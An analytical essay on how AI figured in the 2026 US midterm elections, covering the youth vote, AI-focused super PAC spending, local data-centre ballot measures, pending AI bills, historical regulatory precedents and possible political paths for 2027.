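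Polls can be used to argue that AI mattered to voters or that it didn't. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. As in earlier surveys, AI seemed to matter far more once a pollster mentioned it. Campaigners can use that, but it is weak evidence that AI changed votes.

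It is also unclear why worry about AI would have favoured Democrats. In September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Democrats may have changed that during the campaign. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* (The Information) attributes the party's victories at least partly to its use of anxiety about AI.

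### How young people voted

Young voters favoured Democrats more than any other age group. Estimates of their House vote range from 66% Democratic and 31% Republican (Fortune) to 73% and 25% (Suzuki, *Flow of young voters between 2024 and 2026*, 2026). In early figures from CIRCLE's *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026), people over 65 voted 47% Democratic and 51% Republican.

But under-30s cast only about 10% of the votes, so their support added between 3.5 and 4.8 points to the Democrats' national lead. If they had favored Democrats by 14 points, as they did in the 2024 House elections, they would have added 1.4 points. Their shift since 2024 was therefore worth about 2 to 3.5 points nationally, enough to tip close seats but not to produce a landslide.

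A general reaction against the president and the war explains the swing better than AI does. Young voters' top issues were the economy and jobs, then health care, then the war in Iran. Some who chose "jobs" may have had AI in mind, but could equally have meant wages or prices. The swing also reached groups with very different views. CIRCLE's *In Shift From 2024, Young Men, White Youth, Non-College Youth* reports that 59% of young rural voters chose a Democrat for the House, although 60% had voted for Donald Trump two years earlier. Young men, who worry less about AI than young women do, also moved sharply.

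To isolate AI's effect, researchers could compare the swing in districts where companies had proposed data centres with the swing in otherwise similar districts. They could also ask the same people about AI before and after the campaign.

Many young people were not voting for either party. Suzuki, a researcher at CIRCLE, used a NORC survey of more than 110,000 registered voters to compare how people voted in 2024 and 2026. Among young people who had voted for Trump, 34% did not vote in 2026, three times as many as switched to the Democrats (11%). The survey classed 75% of all registered under-30s as non-voters. That is probably too high, because if about 54% of young citizens were registered, as in 2022, it implies a turnout of only 14%, half of CIRCLE's estimate. NORC used a model to predict who would vote instead of checking official records.

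### Campaign money and data centres

AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million on the 2026 campaign, according to Gage. Groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million of this, and groups favouring faster development spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future, the best-known group favouring faster development, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It lost every competitive race it entered in November, though Gage counts three such races and Hashim counts one.

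The groups favouring regulation did better, but their results closely follow party lines. Gage lists nine candidates backed by the Public First network. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost, which is roughly what would have happened if the money had made no difference. Two other groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but most were Republicans in a very bad year for the party.

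This money did not come from young people either. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and teachers' unions helped fund one of the other groups. Young people who want regulation may benefit from these allies, but an AI company that pays for a campaign will probably favor the regulation that suits it.

Local votes on data centres provide better evidence of what voters think, because the question was on the ballot. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These places are not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where residents already object. The results are also not broken down by age, so they cannot show whether young people led the opposition or stayed at home while their parents voted.

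The votes could still have large effects. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors of temporary bans affecting about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. Such bans would constrain AI companies much more than anything student protesters have won, and they would come largely from complaints about noise, land and electricity bills.

### Which demands lawmakers have taken up

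Lawmakers have gone furthest on child safety. A 2025 California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. In Congress, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors.

Lawmakers have mostly told schools to write their own rules on AI. Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026 but let the districts decide most of its content. Students who want limits on AI in lessons therefore need to persuade their local school board. That is a smaller task than persuading a legislature, but they must repeat it in every district.

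Efforts to protect jobs from AI have barely begun. A bill that Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large employers to report the layoffs they make and the jobs they leave unfilled because of AI. Reporting unfilled jobs matters more for young people, since firms have mostly harmed them by not hiring. The reports would not save jobs, but they could give rejected applicants the evidence they lack about whom to blame.

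The closest match to the walkout's demand is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause the development of advanced AI. A pause has much less public support than regulation, so the bill faces doubtful voters as well as a hostile industry. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

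Hashim expects the new Congress to settle between these extremes early in 2027 by passing tough safety standards, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. This would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed such rules and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

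Even after a landslide, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass the bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat agreed, that would require 12 Republican senators and about 34 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks that Trump might sign after a landslide defeat, but concedes that nothing about him is certain.

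Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas on how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Young people could testify publicly at hearings, as the Parkland pupils and the social media campaigner Emma Lembke did. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) expects more activity in the states too.

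### Whether laws against visible harms would reduce catastrophic risk

Most of the demands lawmakers have taken up concern harms people can already see. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws against these harms would also reduce catastrophic AI risk. They could if they create powers that governments can use for other purposes. An agency that tests chatbots for dangerous advice to teenagers needs engineers, access to models and authority to delay a release, and it could use all three when testing whether a model escapes human control.

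Drug regulation offers a precedent for how visible harm from one product can lead to stricter control of all products of its kind. In the early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States had largely kept it off the market, but the scandal helped Congress pass a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that any new drug worked before selling it.

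Nuclear testing offers a less encouraging example. In the 1950s parents learned that fallout was reaching their children's milk and teeth, and their protests helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. The fallout that had alarmed parents largely stopped, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Public interest in disarmament declined for years, although the danger of nuclear war remained.

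AI companies could respond in the same way. They could block teenagers from chatbots while training more dangerous models for businesses or their own research. They could also build data centres abroad, or use scarce computing power to train models instead of serving customers. Yet limits on data centres might slow the development of the most advanced models, even though voters passed them for other reasons, because training such models takes enormous computing power.

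The most important distinction is probably whether a law regulates a product's users, as age limits do, or its developer. Even testing before release can miss models that companies use only internally. Incident reports, independent audits and limits on the largest training runs apply to the developer regardless of who the customer is. Campaigners worried about catastrophe could therefore support a child-safety bill while pressing for it to include these measures.

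### How Europe differs

Young Europeans have had some routes to power that young Americans lack. Germany's voting system gives a party seats roughly in proportion to its votes, so a movement can strengthen a small party without winning districts. The Greens won 14.8% of the vote in 2021, up from 8.9% in 2017, and joined the government. Also in 2021, young plaintiffs, including the Fridays for Future activist Luisa Neubauer, won a case at Germany's Constitutional Court, which ruled that the climate law left too much of the burden to later years. The government then moved its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

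These gains did not last. The Greens won 34% of the vote among Germans under 25 in the 2019 European Parliament elections, but only 11% in 2024, when Germany first let 16-year-olds vote in European elections. Lowering the voting age gives young people more votes but doesn't ensure that they will keep supporting the same cause.

The European Union passed its main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, without a youth movement. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as systems that read emotions in schools and workplaces, and requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Officials and experts drafted it and companies lobbied over it, while few citizens marched for or against it. Mass protest is evidently not necessary to pass an AI law. But when the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay some of the Act's rules, the Act had few organized defenders outside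 specialist groups.

European citizens can ask the European Commission for a new law by collecting a million signatures, and some countries let 16-year-olds sign. The Commission must reply but does not have to act. Any European law would also leave American companies free to develop models at home, so young Europeans who fear an AI catastrophe depend partly on US government decisions.

### Four possible paths

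An alliance across ages could form if students, parents and unions agree on one demand, and if older people stay as worried as they are now. Irreplaceable is planning for this, and wants every politician seeking its supporters' votes in 2028 to endorse its three aims. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how opposition to AI already crosses party lines. An early sign of an alliance would be large unions and student groups signing a shared list of federal demands in 2027, especially if it included limits on advanced AI as well as protection for workers. Such an alliance would have more votes and money than young people have alone, but young people might have little say in it.

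A youth-led movement would probably need a harm that hits many young people at once and that they can blame on someone. A collapse in hiring for the class of 2027 might do it. Jackson and colleagues noted that AI had not caused mass unemployment by August 2026. The movement would also need to protest repeatedly. António Valentim found that repeated exposure to Fridays for Future strikes mattered for their effect on German voters. A second national walkout would be a sign of such a movement if students chose the date and demands themselves and drew larger crowds at the same campuses.

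AI could also split the parties. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the pressure to deliver results to divide Democrats, who won with many different kinds of candidate. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* raises the possibility of a politician taking over a party by making AI a central issue, as Trump did with trade. Such a split would require a prominent presidential candidate to make AI a divisive issue and donors on each side to fund the fight. A split between the parties would reopen the partisan gap in Pew's polls, while one within the Democratic Party would divide its members of Congress over a ban on new data centres or a pause. Young people could then gain influence in Democratic primaries while losing Republican allies.

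Finally, modest reforms could calm the anger. Congress could pass rules on children's chatbots and require companies to publish safety tests, companies could accept them, and voters could turn to other matters. This is the most likely path for 2027, because both parties campaigned on child safety and a president who opposes strict rules could still sign mild ones. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best time to pass AI law is between the midterms and the next primaries, which also gives lawmakers a reason to settle for what can pass quickly. An early sign would be AI companies endorsing the main bill while the share of young people angry about AI falls. But a law on chatbots would not help graduates find work, so if hiring kept getting worse, the anger might return before the presidential election.
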